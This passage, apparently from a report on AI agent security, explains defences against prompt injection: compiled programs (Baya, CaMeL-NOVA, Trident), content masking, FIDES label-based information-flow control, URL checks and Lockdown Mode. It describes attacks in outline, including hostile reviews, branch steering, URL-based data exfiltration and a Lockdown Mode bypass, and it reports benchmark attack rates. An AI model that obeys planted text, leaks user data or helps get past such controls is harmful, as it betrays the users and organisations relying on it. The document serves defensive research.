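The user from the first section wants the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in their cart. If the shop offers typed functions for searching and for the cart, a planner might write this before it contacts the shop:

```
products = search_products("noise-cancelling headphones")

affordable = [p for p in products
              if p.price < 200 and p.in_stock and p.rating is not None]

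if not affordable:
    report("Nothing suitable found")
else:
    best = max(affordable, key=lambda p: p.rating)
    add_to_cart(best.sku, quantity=1)
```

The second statement keeps only products that are cheap enough, in stock and rated. The last two lines pick the product with the highest rating and use its product code to add one to the cart.

| Step | What an outsider can change | What an outsider cannot change |
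|---|---|---|
| Search | Which products appear, by wording a listing to match | The search terms or the shop |
| Filter | The price a seller enters for a product | The $200 limit |
| Choice | A product's rating, through fake reviews | The rule that the highest rating wins |
| Cart | Which of the remaining products goes in | The quantity, or the fact that the program does nothing else |

A review that tells the agent to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair has no effect here, because the program never reads reviews and it checks the price with arithmetic. Text on the site can't make the program open the user's email either, because the program contains no call to open email.

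Now suppose the user wants the most comfortable pair under $200. The program has to call a quarantined model to read the reviews and score each pair for comfort. A hostile review can raise a bad pair's score, and the agent may buy it. This is outcome manipulation, but the attacker can only influence which headphones under $200 the agent picks, because the price filter has already run. If the filter instead relied on the quarantined model to find prices in product descriptions, hostile text could also get headphones over $200 past it.

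A fixed program can also fail even when there is no attacker. The search might return replacement ear pads at $15 with a perfect rating from one customer, and this program would buy them. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who types "furnture". A reactive agent sees that there are no results and corrects the spelling, whereas a compiled program may search for the misspelled word and stop. The planner can include a retry, but only for problems it anticipates.

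### Which tasks fit

Piet and colleagues argue in the same position paper that web agents should work this way by default, which they call compile-and-execute. They sort tasks by what the program would need:

- A task is "safe" if fixed code can do it without calling a model at run time, as with the best-rated headphones.
- It is "safe with influence" if a model has to interpret some text but the possible steps are fixed, as with the most comfortable pair.
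- It is "replan-needed" if the steps themselves come from what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to carry out every action item in their inbox.

The last two can sound alike. In 2023, Willison wanted an assistant that could add the action items from an email to a to-do list. A program can do that, because each item becomes another entry on the list, but it can't carry out the items, since nobody knows in advance which actions they will require.

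Six annotators applied these labels to the 860 tasks that Piet and colleagues count in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. They labelled 81% safe, 19% safe with influence and none replan-needed. Nobody ran an agent for this analysis. The annotators assumed that every site had a complete, trustworthy interface, so the figures describe what a program could do if such interfaces existed.

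Existing interfaces fall well short of that. The forum's own interface has only 16 operations, which are enough for 33% of its tasks. Voting and replying, for example, work only through the web page.

### How Baya builds and runs a program

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built such interfaces for four of the WebArena sites, along with an agent called Baya that uses them. Each interface, which they call a Trusted Website API, combines the site's existing operations with new ones that drive a hidden browser through tasks such as voting. It specifies each operation's inputs, outputs, preconditions, effects and possible errors.

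The researchers built these by hand, partly because the official documentation was unreliable. The shop's documentation lists size and colour as optional when adding a product to the cart, but adding clothes or shoes fails without them.

Once the interface exists, Baya handles each request in four stages:

1. A coding agent receives the request and searches a catalogue for the operations it needs. GitLab, the code-hosting service, has 1,028 of them, so the agent loads the details of only a few. It works in a sandbox with no network access and no login credentials.
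2. The agent writes a Python program and tests it against mocked responses, which are invented replies that stand in for the real site. The tests check that the program copes with empty results, missing fields and failed requests, and that it looks up identifiers instead of guessing them.
3. A separate process, which does have the credentials, runs the program on the live site. If the program needs a model to interpret text, that model has no tools and returns only a value.
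4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives the old program and a restricted error message, then writes a new version. It can do this up to three times.

The fourth stage could undo the protection of the other three because it gives the planner information from the live site. Chow and colleagues therefore allow only messages generated by the trusted interface, such as one stating that a quantity is required. These messages may not repeat a product description, a username or anything else from the site's content. If any operation breaks this rule by copying a stranger's text into an error message, that text reaches the planner. Chow and colleagues place this case outside their threat model. Anyone who builds a similar system should check error messages as carefully as ordinary results.

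Baya protects only against control-flow hijacking. It has none of CaMeL's rules about where a value came from, so a seller who gets the agent to choose the wrong product has not broken any of Baya's guarantees.

### What Baya achieved

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two reactive agents on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, a corrected version of the WebArena benchmark. One had only a browser, and the other also had the same interfaces and site-specific advice as Baya. The security tests used WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks on websites.

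| | Baya | Reactive agent with browser and interfaces | Reactive agent with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attack success rate on WASP (agent began to follow the attacker) | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

Surprisingly, the more restricted agent completed more tasks. Chow and colleagues suggest that this is because focused operations are easier to use than a whole browser, and because models are good at writing complete programs.

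Baya's advantage is uneven, though. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 81.9% of the tasks and the better reactive agent 59.0%, but with GPT-5.6 Luna the gap was only 2.4 percentage points. Much of the lead comes from the forum, where Baya beat both reactive agents by at least 39.6 points with every model. On the other three sites combined, Baya kept a clear lead only with Claude. The published percentages work out to 335 of 475 tasks for Baya with GPT-5.6 Luna, against 363 for the reactive agent with the same interfaces. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, Baya completed 364 and that reactive agent 366.

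The results on the shopping sites are weaker partly because a web page sometimes offers a shortcut. A person can repeat an order by clicking "Reorder", while Baya has to find the customer and the order, create a cart, add the item, supply the address and payment details, and submit it all.

The 16.2% and 25.5% attack figures count cases in which planted text influenced what the agent did along the way. Completed attacks were rare even without Baya's protection, with the reactive agents' rate at 0% in every combination of model and site except one, where it was 5.6%. Baya scored 0% on both measures across 84 attack scenarios per model, but the attack texts were all fixed in advance. Its design is better evidence of its security, since the planner never receives the planted text.

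Baya sometimes completed fewer of the legitimate tasks in the security tests. In the forum tests with Claude, it completed 61.1%, compared with 91.7% for the reactive agent with interfaces, and no attack affected either agent.

Baya is slow mainly because it writes and tests a new program for every request. An earlier version, which wrote a structured list of steps instead of Python, took only 82 seconds. With Claude, however, it averaged a 66.9% success rate across the four sites, compared with 82.4% for the Python version. Companies that repeat the same tasks could save and reuse the programs. A person can also read a saved program before it runs, which isn't possible with a reactive agent because its steps don't exist yet.

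Chow and colleagues also compared Baya with Untrusted Content Masking, which hides text written by outsiders from the planner but lets the planner choose steps as it goes. They could compare the two only on GitLab, because masking also needs rules written for each site. Baya completed 92.9% of 154 ordinary tasks, and masking completed 75.3%. In the 48 GitLab attack scenarios, no attack succeeded against either system, and both completed all the legitimate tasks. Masking was slower and more expensive than Baya, taking 469 seconds per task and costing about $4.

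### Agents that work from screenshots

Baya's approach doesn't work for an agent that has only a picture of the screen. The planner can write `add_to_cart` in advance, but without a screenshot it can't give a button's coordinates or determine whether a browser is already open or a pop-up is in the way.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. The planner still writes one program without seeing the screen, but the program has a branch for each situation the planner can foresee. Each part of it follows the same pattern:

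1. The program asks a quarantined vision model what is on the screen.
2. A second quarantined call compares the answer with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a login page is showing.
3. The interpreter follows the branch for that result and performs its action, for example a click at coordinates the vision model has supplied.

The programs are long, averaging 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, where the tools are typed. Roughly half of each program is fallback steps that don't run. Some branches cover routine matters such as cookie banners, and the planner's standing instructions explain how to handle those.

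CaMeL-NOVA succeeded on 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 for a version without these instructions and checks.

CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. This headline figure is based on 109 automatically graded tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of them at least once in five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt.

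The first-attempt figure of 28% is more useful for most purposes, because in real use nobody can reset the computer after a failed attempt, and actions such as sending an email can't be undone. The comparison with the unprotected model is also lenient, because Foerster and colleagues limited that model to 15 steps per task to save time and money. It scored 37.7% on the benchmark, well below its published 58.1% with 50 steps. Even so, the result is better than one might expect from an agent whose planner can't see the screen. They found that it depended mostly on the quality of the planner, so stronger planners should improve it.

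### Choosing a branch for the attacker

The planner in CaMeL-NOVA never receives the screen's contents, but the vision model does. If content controlled by an outsider, such as an advertisement, causes the vision model to output something false, the program can take a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The agent takes only steps the planner approved, but the result may still be what the attacker wanted, such as a visit to a malicious site.

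Of the two defences tested, one compared the vision model's answers with the page's underlying structure, and the other used a second model as a check. Attacks got past both. Stricter checks caused more false alarms, so the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks.

Branch steering is possible in any program that branches on untrusted content, but it does more harm when the actions are clicks. A false answer in the headphones program can put the wrong product in the cart, but `add_to_cart` always performs the same operation, whereas the effect of a click depends on where it lands. Piet and colleagues point out that if the vision model returns the wrong coordinates, the planned click can press a button the planner never intended, even though the program hasn't changed. CaMeL's rules about trusted values don't help much either, because a rule about clicks would have to account for what each click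 does, so Foerster and colleagues left those rules out.

This is a strong argument for using named operations instead of screenshots in a system that must handle payments or private records, even though somebody has to build the operations.

### The cost of building interfaces

Baya's results depend on work that its time and cost figures leave out. People studied four websites and filled the gaps they found in the sites' interfaces, and they would have to repeat some of this work whenever a site changed. A company could justify that for the five or six systems its staff use every day, but not for every shop or supplier an agent might visit.

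Letting a model build the interfaces would take less work, but it would give attackers a new way in, because the model would have to explore the live site and read its reviews and comments. Hostile text there could lead the model to write a function that appears to fetch reviews but also sends data elsewhere. Every later program that used the function would then be compromised, however carefully the planner was isolated. Piet and colleagues suggest building from trusted material, such as the site's own source code or recordings from test accounts, and having people or analysis tools check each function before anyone relies on it. Making this work for many sites is still an open problem.

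Chow and colleagues accept that reactive agents are the better choice for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration, and for work that crosses many sites. Their tests of Baya don't cover the last case, because they left out all 31 tasks that involved more than one site.

### Tasks whose steps come from what the agent reads

A more basic objection is that people often delegate work without knowing what it involves. In the main example from *Trident* (2026), a manager forwards an email from a caterer that contains an invoice and several requests, and the user asks the agent to deal with them. Nobody can write the program for this task until someone has read the email.

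The paper tests this with a new benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, at least part of the plan depends on untrusted content. When no attack was present, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because it completed so few tasks.

These figures probably overstate the problem with fixed programs. Of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, 574 ended because one of CaMeL's rules about untrusted values blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker. Another 377 failed because the quarantined model could not extract the information. A program with branches can in principle do 22 of the 45 tasks, because the request specifies the action and the content only settles a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue has confirmed. The 18 tasks in which the content determines which actions to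 take, and how many, are clearer counterexamples.

*Trident* compromises by letting the planner change its plan after asking questions about the content. The planner never sees the text, and a quarantined model answers only from a fixed set of options. Each answer uses up part of a budget according to how much information it could carry, so a yes-or-no answer uses one bit. Signals such as a failed request count against a second budget. If the budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. If both are zero, nothing the attacker writes can change what the agent visibly does.

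The bound is exact but fairly loose in practice. A typical run on the new benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for other signals. Even 24 bits allow more than 16 million courses of action. In the main tests the budgets were too large to have any effect, so the protection came from the policy, user approvals and hiding the text.

Under attack, the system completed 54% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs when the simulated user approved every request, and in none when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. On the 18 hardest tasks, the system completed only 22% to 41%. For a request such as "do what this email says", no system can reliably tell the user's wishes from an attacker's, because the user has let whoever wrote the email decide what the agent should do.

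A developer could try to avoid these problems by writing a program with a branch for every request an email could contain. Each extra branch makes the program more useful but also gives an attacker another option. For example, an office assistant's program might be able to pay, cancel, forward or delete, with a quarantined model choosing which action applies. Hostile text could influence that choice and trigger any of the four actions. Piet and colleagues note that if the program may run any action a model proposes, the result is a reactive agent again.

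A fixed program works well for the invoice agent from the previous section. It would pay each approved, unpaid invoice in the purchasing system to the account in the vendor's record. It would never renew the document-signing subscription, because nobody wrote that step, and it wouldn't report that the subscription was about to lapse unless someone had included a check for it.

### How well WebArena represents office work

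Whether fixed programs could become the default depends on how common such open-ended requests are. The annotators found none in WebArena. For AgentDojo, *Trident* uses a count of 20 data-dependent tasks, broader than Xiang and colleagues' count of six. On those 20 tasks, CaMeL and a similar system completed 14% to 22% of runs under attack.

Benchmarks are a poor guide to how often this happens at work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. WebArena covers 39.1% of the work domains and 43.9% of the skills. That is respectable compared with the other benchmarks, but a domain counts as covered even if very few tasks belong to it. Across all the benchmarks, management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%,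 although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. Such tasks are also the easiest to turn into a program. A request to sort out whatever the caterer wants is hard to grade and hard to compile for much the same reason. WebArena Verified favours clear, checkable tasks even more, and Chow and colleagues removed another 42 tasks as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible. The finding that no WebArena task needs replanning is therefore weak evidence of how often a manager's or a lawyer's requests would need it. Nobody has measured that, and it probably varies a great deal between a payments department, where most of the work follows a procedure, and an executive's inbox.

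The 81% figure is uncertain for another reason. On the four sites that Baya uses, the annotators expected about 16% of tasks to need a model at run time, but Baya's programs called one in only 1.8% of runs. The annotators may have been too cautious. Baya is also instructed to prefer fixed matching rules, which may miss what a model would catch. For example, Chow and colleagues note that searching for the word "small" isn't enough to find reviewers who complain that a product's ear cups are too small.

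Piet and colleagues suggest that companies compile tasks into fixed programs where possible and handle the rest under tighter limits. When a program reaches a situation it has no branch for, it can stop and report the problem, or the planner can write a new program from an error code and the user's clarification. The system should switch to a reactive agent only if the user agrees, and that agent should either be read-only or need approval for each change. Switching without asking would let hostile text steer the agent again, and an attacker might be able to trigger the switch by making the program fail.

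## Hiding untrusted content and tracking where data goes

A planner that writes its whole program in advance can't look at a page and then decide what to do next. A planner could do so safely if software first removed untrusted text from the page. Another option is to let the agent read the text, track what it has read, and restrict its later actions accordingly. Both designs let the planner choose its steps as it goes, but they require someone to mark which content is untrusted.

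### How masking works

A browser holds each page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. A shop's reviews usually sit in the same kind of element every time, so software can find and hide them without reading them. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, build a defence on this. On a page of headphones, it would work as follows:

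1. The site's owner marks every element whose content the owner can't vouch for, such as a review, a username or an advertisement.
2. When the page loads, a script hides the marked content and shows a placeholder instead, for example `id: review:3`. The script also hides marked elements that the page adds later.
3. The agent receives the page in this form. It still gets the search box, the filters and the "Add to cart" button, and it can click a placeholder that happens to be a link.
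4. If the agent needs something from a hidden review, it names the placeholder, asks a question and specifies the type of answer. The answer can be a yes or no (a boolean), a number within a stated range, a date, or one item from a list of up to ten options.
5. A quarantined model reads that one element and answers. Software discards the model's reasoning and passes on the answer only if it fits the requested type.

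The agent might ask whether a reviewer finds the headphones comfortable and get back "true". An instruction in the review to buy a different pair can't fit in a true-or-false answer.

Nikolić and colleagues built ten test sites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks needed only trusted parts of the page, such as a filter for clothes in size S. The other half needed hidden content, such as the number of votes on a forum post. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking raised the median cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and task group. About 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to process.

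The researchers designed these sites themselves, so the labels were correct from the start. GitLab is a harder test because its designers never planned for masking. The researchers labelled it by hand and tested the agents on 41 task templates from WebArena. The agents solved most of them but gave up on four that required free text, such as the name of a project's main contributor. When the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved, the agents did as well as they had without masking. However, this brings back the approval prompt and the risk that the user approves something hostile.

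For the security test, the researchers planted attacks with 12 different goals in GitLab issues. The original attacks from the WASP benchmark no longer worked on recent models, so they changed the user's task to make the agent read the planted text closely. They also refined the attacks over up to five rounds, then settled on one text per goal. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 was 17% with no defence, 8% with a warning in the agent's instructions, and 0% with masking. The first two figures have margins of error of eight percentage points, so the test gives little evidence of how much the warning helps. The 0% result is more reliable than the small sample alone would justify, because masking keeps the planted text from reaching the agent.

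The guarantee depends on correct labels. When the researchers left the issue description unmasked, which contained the attacks, the attack success rate rose to 6%. This one labelling mistake reduced the protection to roughly what the warning provided.

### Relying on the site's owner

Masking relies on the site's owner putting nothing hostile in the parts of the page they control. Nikolić and colleagues argue that any guarantee requires trusting someone, and that visiting a malicious site is unsafe with or without masking. They cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, and suggest that browsers apply masking to a list of trusted sites and use weaker defences elsewhere.

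This is reasonable for an agent that works in GitLab all day, but less so for one that compares twenty small suppliers, because most of them wouldn't be on any list.

An honest site owner can also mislabel a page. The researchers treat a shop's official product listings as trusted, but they treat Booking.com's listings as untrusted because property owners write them. A marketplace that sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers would have to make this distinction throughout the site. Some owners may also prefer to label less content as untrusted, since masking hides the advertisements that pay for the site.

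Only 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. But most site owners have not written any, so the researchers tested whether a model could do it for them. They first replaced all the text on a page with a note of its length, so that hostile text could not influence the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposed rules over three rounds, using the page's structure and a short description of the site. The table compares its choices with labels made by people.

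| Site | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

The F1 score combines misses and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. Misses matter more, because unnecessary masking mostly leads to extra questions. The percentages are shares of everything that either the people or the model marked. Of the element types that were really untrusted, the model missed about one in ten on GitLab and one in fifteen on Booking.com. A type is a group of elements with the same tag and class, so one miss could leave every comment of that type unmasked. Inferred labels are therefore a useful extra layer on sites that don't provide their own, but they don't extend the guarantee to those sites.

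### What a typed answer can carry

Even with perfect labels, the quarantined model still reads hostile text, and the design assumes that an attacker may control its answers completely. The attacker's influence then depends on the number of possible answers. An answer chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits, the measure *Trident* uses for its budgets.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | Bits |
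|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| Whole number from 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | About 10 |
| Any date with a four-digit year | About 3.65 million | About 22 |

The agent may ask five questions about each element, so the answers together can carry more information than one alone. Five choices from ten options allow 100,000 combinations, or nearly 17 bits. Five dates could carry more than 100 bits, which in principle is enough for a short message. But the planner will use each answer as a date, so the message has no effect unless the planner decodes it. The agent's instructions also forbid it to extract hidden text letter by letter, since that would expose the planner to the text.

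The number of bits limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad the worst one is. If the invoice agent asks whether the bank account on an invoice matches the vendor's usual account, one false "yes" could send $4,900 to a thief. The destination rule from the invoice example would stop this payment because it has ordinary software compare the accounts.

Nikolić and colleagues looked for such cases by having a model play an attacker who controls every answer. Most of the attacks it found only made tasks fail, but two affected security. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a code repository. The project names are hidden from the agent, so it goes down the list and asks whether each project is the right one. If the answer is a false "yes" for an attacker's project, the agent invites the colleague to that project instead. In the other, the agent gives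 the wrong person access to a project.

They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering. This works only if the genuine project is also on the list and gets an honest answer.

Averages are harder to corrupt because the quarantined model reads each review in a separate call. If an agent scores 40 reviews from 1 to 5 for comfort, one hostile review can move the average by at most 0.1. An attacker who writes ten of the 40 could move it by a full point, but could also mislead human shoppers.

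### Following data with labels

Masking limits what the agent reads, but if the agent legitimately reads a customer's record, masking doesn't stop it from pasting the record into a web form. Information-flow control addresses this risk by labelling data by source and sensitivity, then checking the labels before the agent uses or sends the data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft that puts two labels on each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but a more useful version lists the people who may read the data.

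When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is labeled untrusted if either source is untrusted. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the result, so if R(x) and R(y) are the readers of x and y, the result's readers are R(x) ∩ R(y).

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the call.
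- The agent may send data only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

The first rule protects against indirect prompt injection and the second against leaks. With only the second rule, an attacker can still trigger an email, but not one that discloses anything to the wrong person.

### A customer record and a web page in one email

Suppose Dana, an account manager, asks an agent to email a customer named Ana with Ana's contract price and the current delivery delay. The price is in the customer record, which Dana, her colleague Lee and Ana may read. The delay is on a carrier's website.

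| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record | Trusted | Dana, Lee, Ana |
| Carrier's web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Draft email | Untrusted | Dana, Lee, Ana |

The draft takes its integrity label from the web page and its readers from the record. If text on the page causes the agent to send the draft to an outside address, the second rule blocks it. The second rule allows the agent to send the draft to Ana, but if the planner has read the web page, the first rule still blocks the email because the page might have prompted it.

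FIDES avoids this by hiding the page from the planner. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than anything the planner has read so far, FIDES stores the data as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. FIDES hides only this stricter data, whereas the privileged model in Willison's design never sees any tool results. A quarantined model writes the body of the email from the hidden page. The planner chose to send the email and took Ana's address from trusted data, so a policy that accepts untrusted text in the body allows the call.

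Ana could still receive a false delivery date or a malicious link in a message from Dana. To prevent that, the agent can request only the delay in days, as a number from 0 to 60, and put it into a sentence the planner wrote. In FIDES, an answer's label includes its type, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page but reject free text from the same page.

The order of the steps matters too. If the planner reads the customer record and then writes a web search, the search terms might contain the contract price. Outsiders can see a web search, so the second rule blocks it. The agent would have to look up the delay first or leave the record in a variable.

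The labels are also useful when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about sales but is not yet allowed to see the figures. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is allowed to read what it writes, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking Alex.

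Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel is more lenient. It allows any post if the agent has read only trusted content, on the reasoning that no outsider could have caused the disclosure, so the user must have intended it. But the model could also have disclosed the data by mistake, and this policy would not block that.

### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model, and one fixed type of attack. With FIDES's checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

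The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels matched the attacks perfectly. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attacks will use. The researchers also reviewed AgentDojo's scoring by hand and removed some apparent successes. Several of these were calls that the policy had blocked or deliberately allowed, but others were attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. Changing the text is a form of outcome manipulation, so the reported zero doesn't fully cover outcome manipulation.

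The checks had a large effect on utility:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, but far fewer than the ordinary agent completed without them. In the travel tasks, the policy let agents use many tools even after reading untrusted text, so hiding that text in variables helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, so the checks should reduce task completion somewhat less as models improve.

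FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or combines, but it doesn't try to stop every leak. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses may learn something from the choice alone. For example, if an agent emails the billing team only when a customer's account is overdue, anyone who notices the email learns that the account is overdue. Preventing this would mean banning almost any visible action after the agent reads something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

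### Why labels spread

Each new source an agent reads can make its context less trusted and shorten the list of people allowed to read its output, and the combining rule never reverses either change. Suppose an agent reads ten emails to Alex from ten different people. After the first email, Alex and the sender may read whatever the agent writes. After the second, only Alex may. The agent can no longer reply to the first sender to confirm lunch, even if the reply uses nothing from the other nine emails.

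In an ordinary program, software can track each value separately. If a line of code calculates a delivery date from an order number without using the customer's phone number, the date doesn't need the phone number's label. A language model takes in its whole context at once, and nobody can yet reliably determine which parts affected a given sentence of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the only safe assumption for now is that the output carries the labels of every input. It calls the result label explosion, where every item ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

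In one Slack task from the FIDES tests, the agent listed all the channels although the user had already named the one it needed, and that unnecessary step made the context untrusted. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so reading the file blocked the payment. Costa and colleagues count these blocks as correct, and they are correct under the FIDES policy, but the user's bill still goes unpaid.

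Microsoft's own product has the same problem. In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the item. The toolkit also treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a web-reading tool gets neither protection from its data nor a warning. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would worsen over-labelling for developers who haven't finished labelling their tools.

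Researchers are looking for ways to narrow the labels. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds a smaller set of messages that would produce much the same response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or altering an input and measuring how much the agent's choice of actions changes. These measurements are estimates, so a policy based on them would lose some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

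A company can also authorise exceptions. Declassification releases a specific piece of sensitive data, and endorsement lets the agent treat an untrusted source as trusted for one purpose. Dana's company might endorse the carrier's delay figure for use in customer emails. A digital signature could show that the figure came from the carrier, but not that it is correct. Deciding who may grant such exceptions, and when, is an old and unsolved problem in information-flow control.

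Browser agents face a further difficulty because a screenshot arrives as a single item, so one review in it makes the whole screenshot untrusted. Masking could help by giving each region its own label for FIDES-style rules to use. Nikolić and colleagues propose this combination but leave it to future work.

### Checking links before the agent opens them

Some controls check only the data leaving the system. They need no labels, and they can help even after an attack has succeeded. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for such controls because filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks. Detecting these attacks is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

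Data can also leave through a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the full address to the site, which often records it. If hostile text gets an agent to put private data in the address, the site's owner can read that data. The user may not notice, because loading an image in the background also sends the address.

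A list of trusted sites helps only partly. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's site. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public pages. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, builds the index. An address in the index existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's data, and the agent can open it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

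Checking addresses against a public index is inconvenient for pages that exist for only one person. A link to the status of a particular order will probably not be in any public index, even if the shop is genuine. The check also covers only the address, so it doesn't make the page's content trustworthy or control what an agent types into a form.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of data can still leak, because an agent's choice among public pages can convey information. The post suggests slowing such leaks by storing pages for a few minutes or preventing repeat visits. It also warns that every product team has to adopt the check. OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

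### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode completely blocks many of the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The mode also switches off Deep Research, file downloads and network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor.

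Lockdown Mode also switches off agent mode. A user who wants headphones could ask ChatGPT about them, but the prices might be out of date and ChatGPT couldn't put anything in a cart. It is therefore mainly a way to protect sensitive conversations by giving up the browser agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls it a "pragmatic concession", and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

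OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the risks that the feature leaves in place. Hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answers. Memory works as before, so injected text stored there might still affect a later chat with the mode switched off. Codex, the coding agent, keeps whatever network access it had.

In company workspaces, connected apps don't switch off automatically, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an action that changes something, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that no attacker will see the result. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data, but it gives the agent more data that an attacker might want.

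OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode stops every leak, and researchers have already found a way around it. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security company Check Point discovered the flaw and OpenAI fixed it on September 18, 2026. The flaw gave access to a user's entire chat history, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

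## Limiting which sites the agent can read and change

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven agentic browsers handle the boundaries between websites. They put test pages on two domains, embedded some inside others, and manually gave each agent the same requests. For example, one page might say that a fictional Alice likes cats while another names a different animal. If an agent working on the first page mentioned the second animal, it had read across the boundary.

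| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Acts when told to do what the page instructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, since a late-January update | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after permission to switch modes | Only after permission |
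| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

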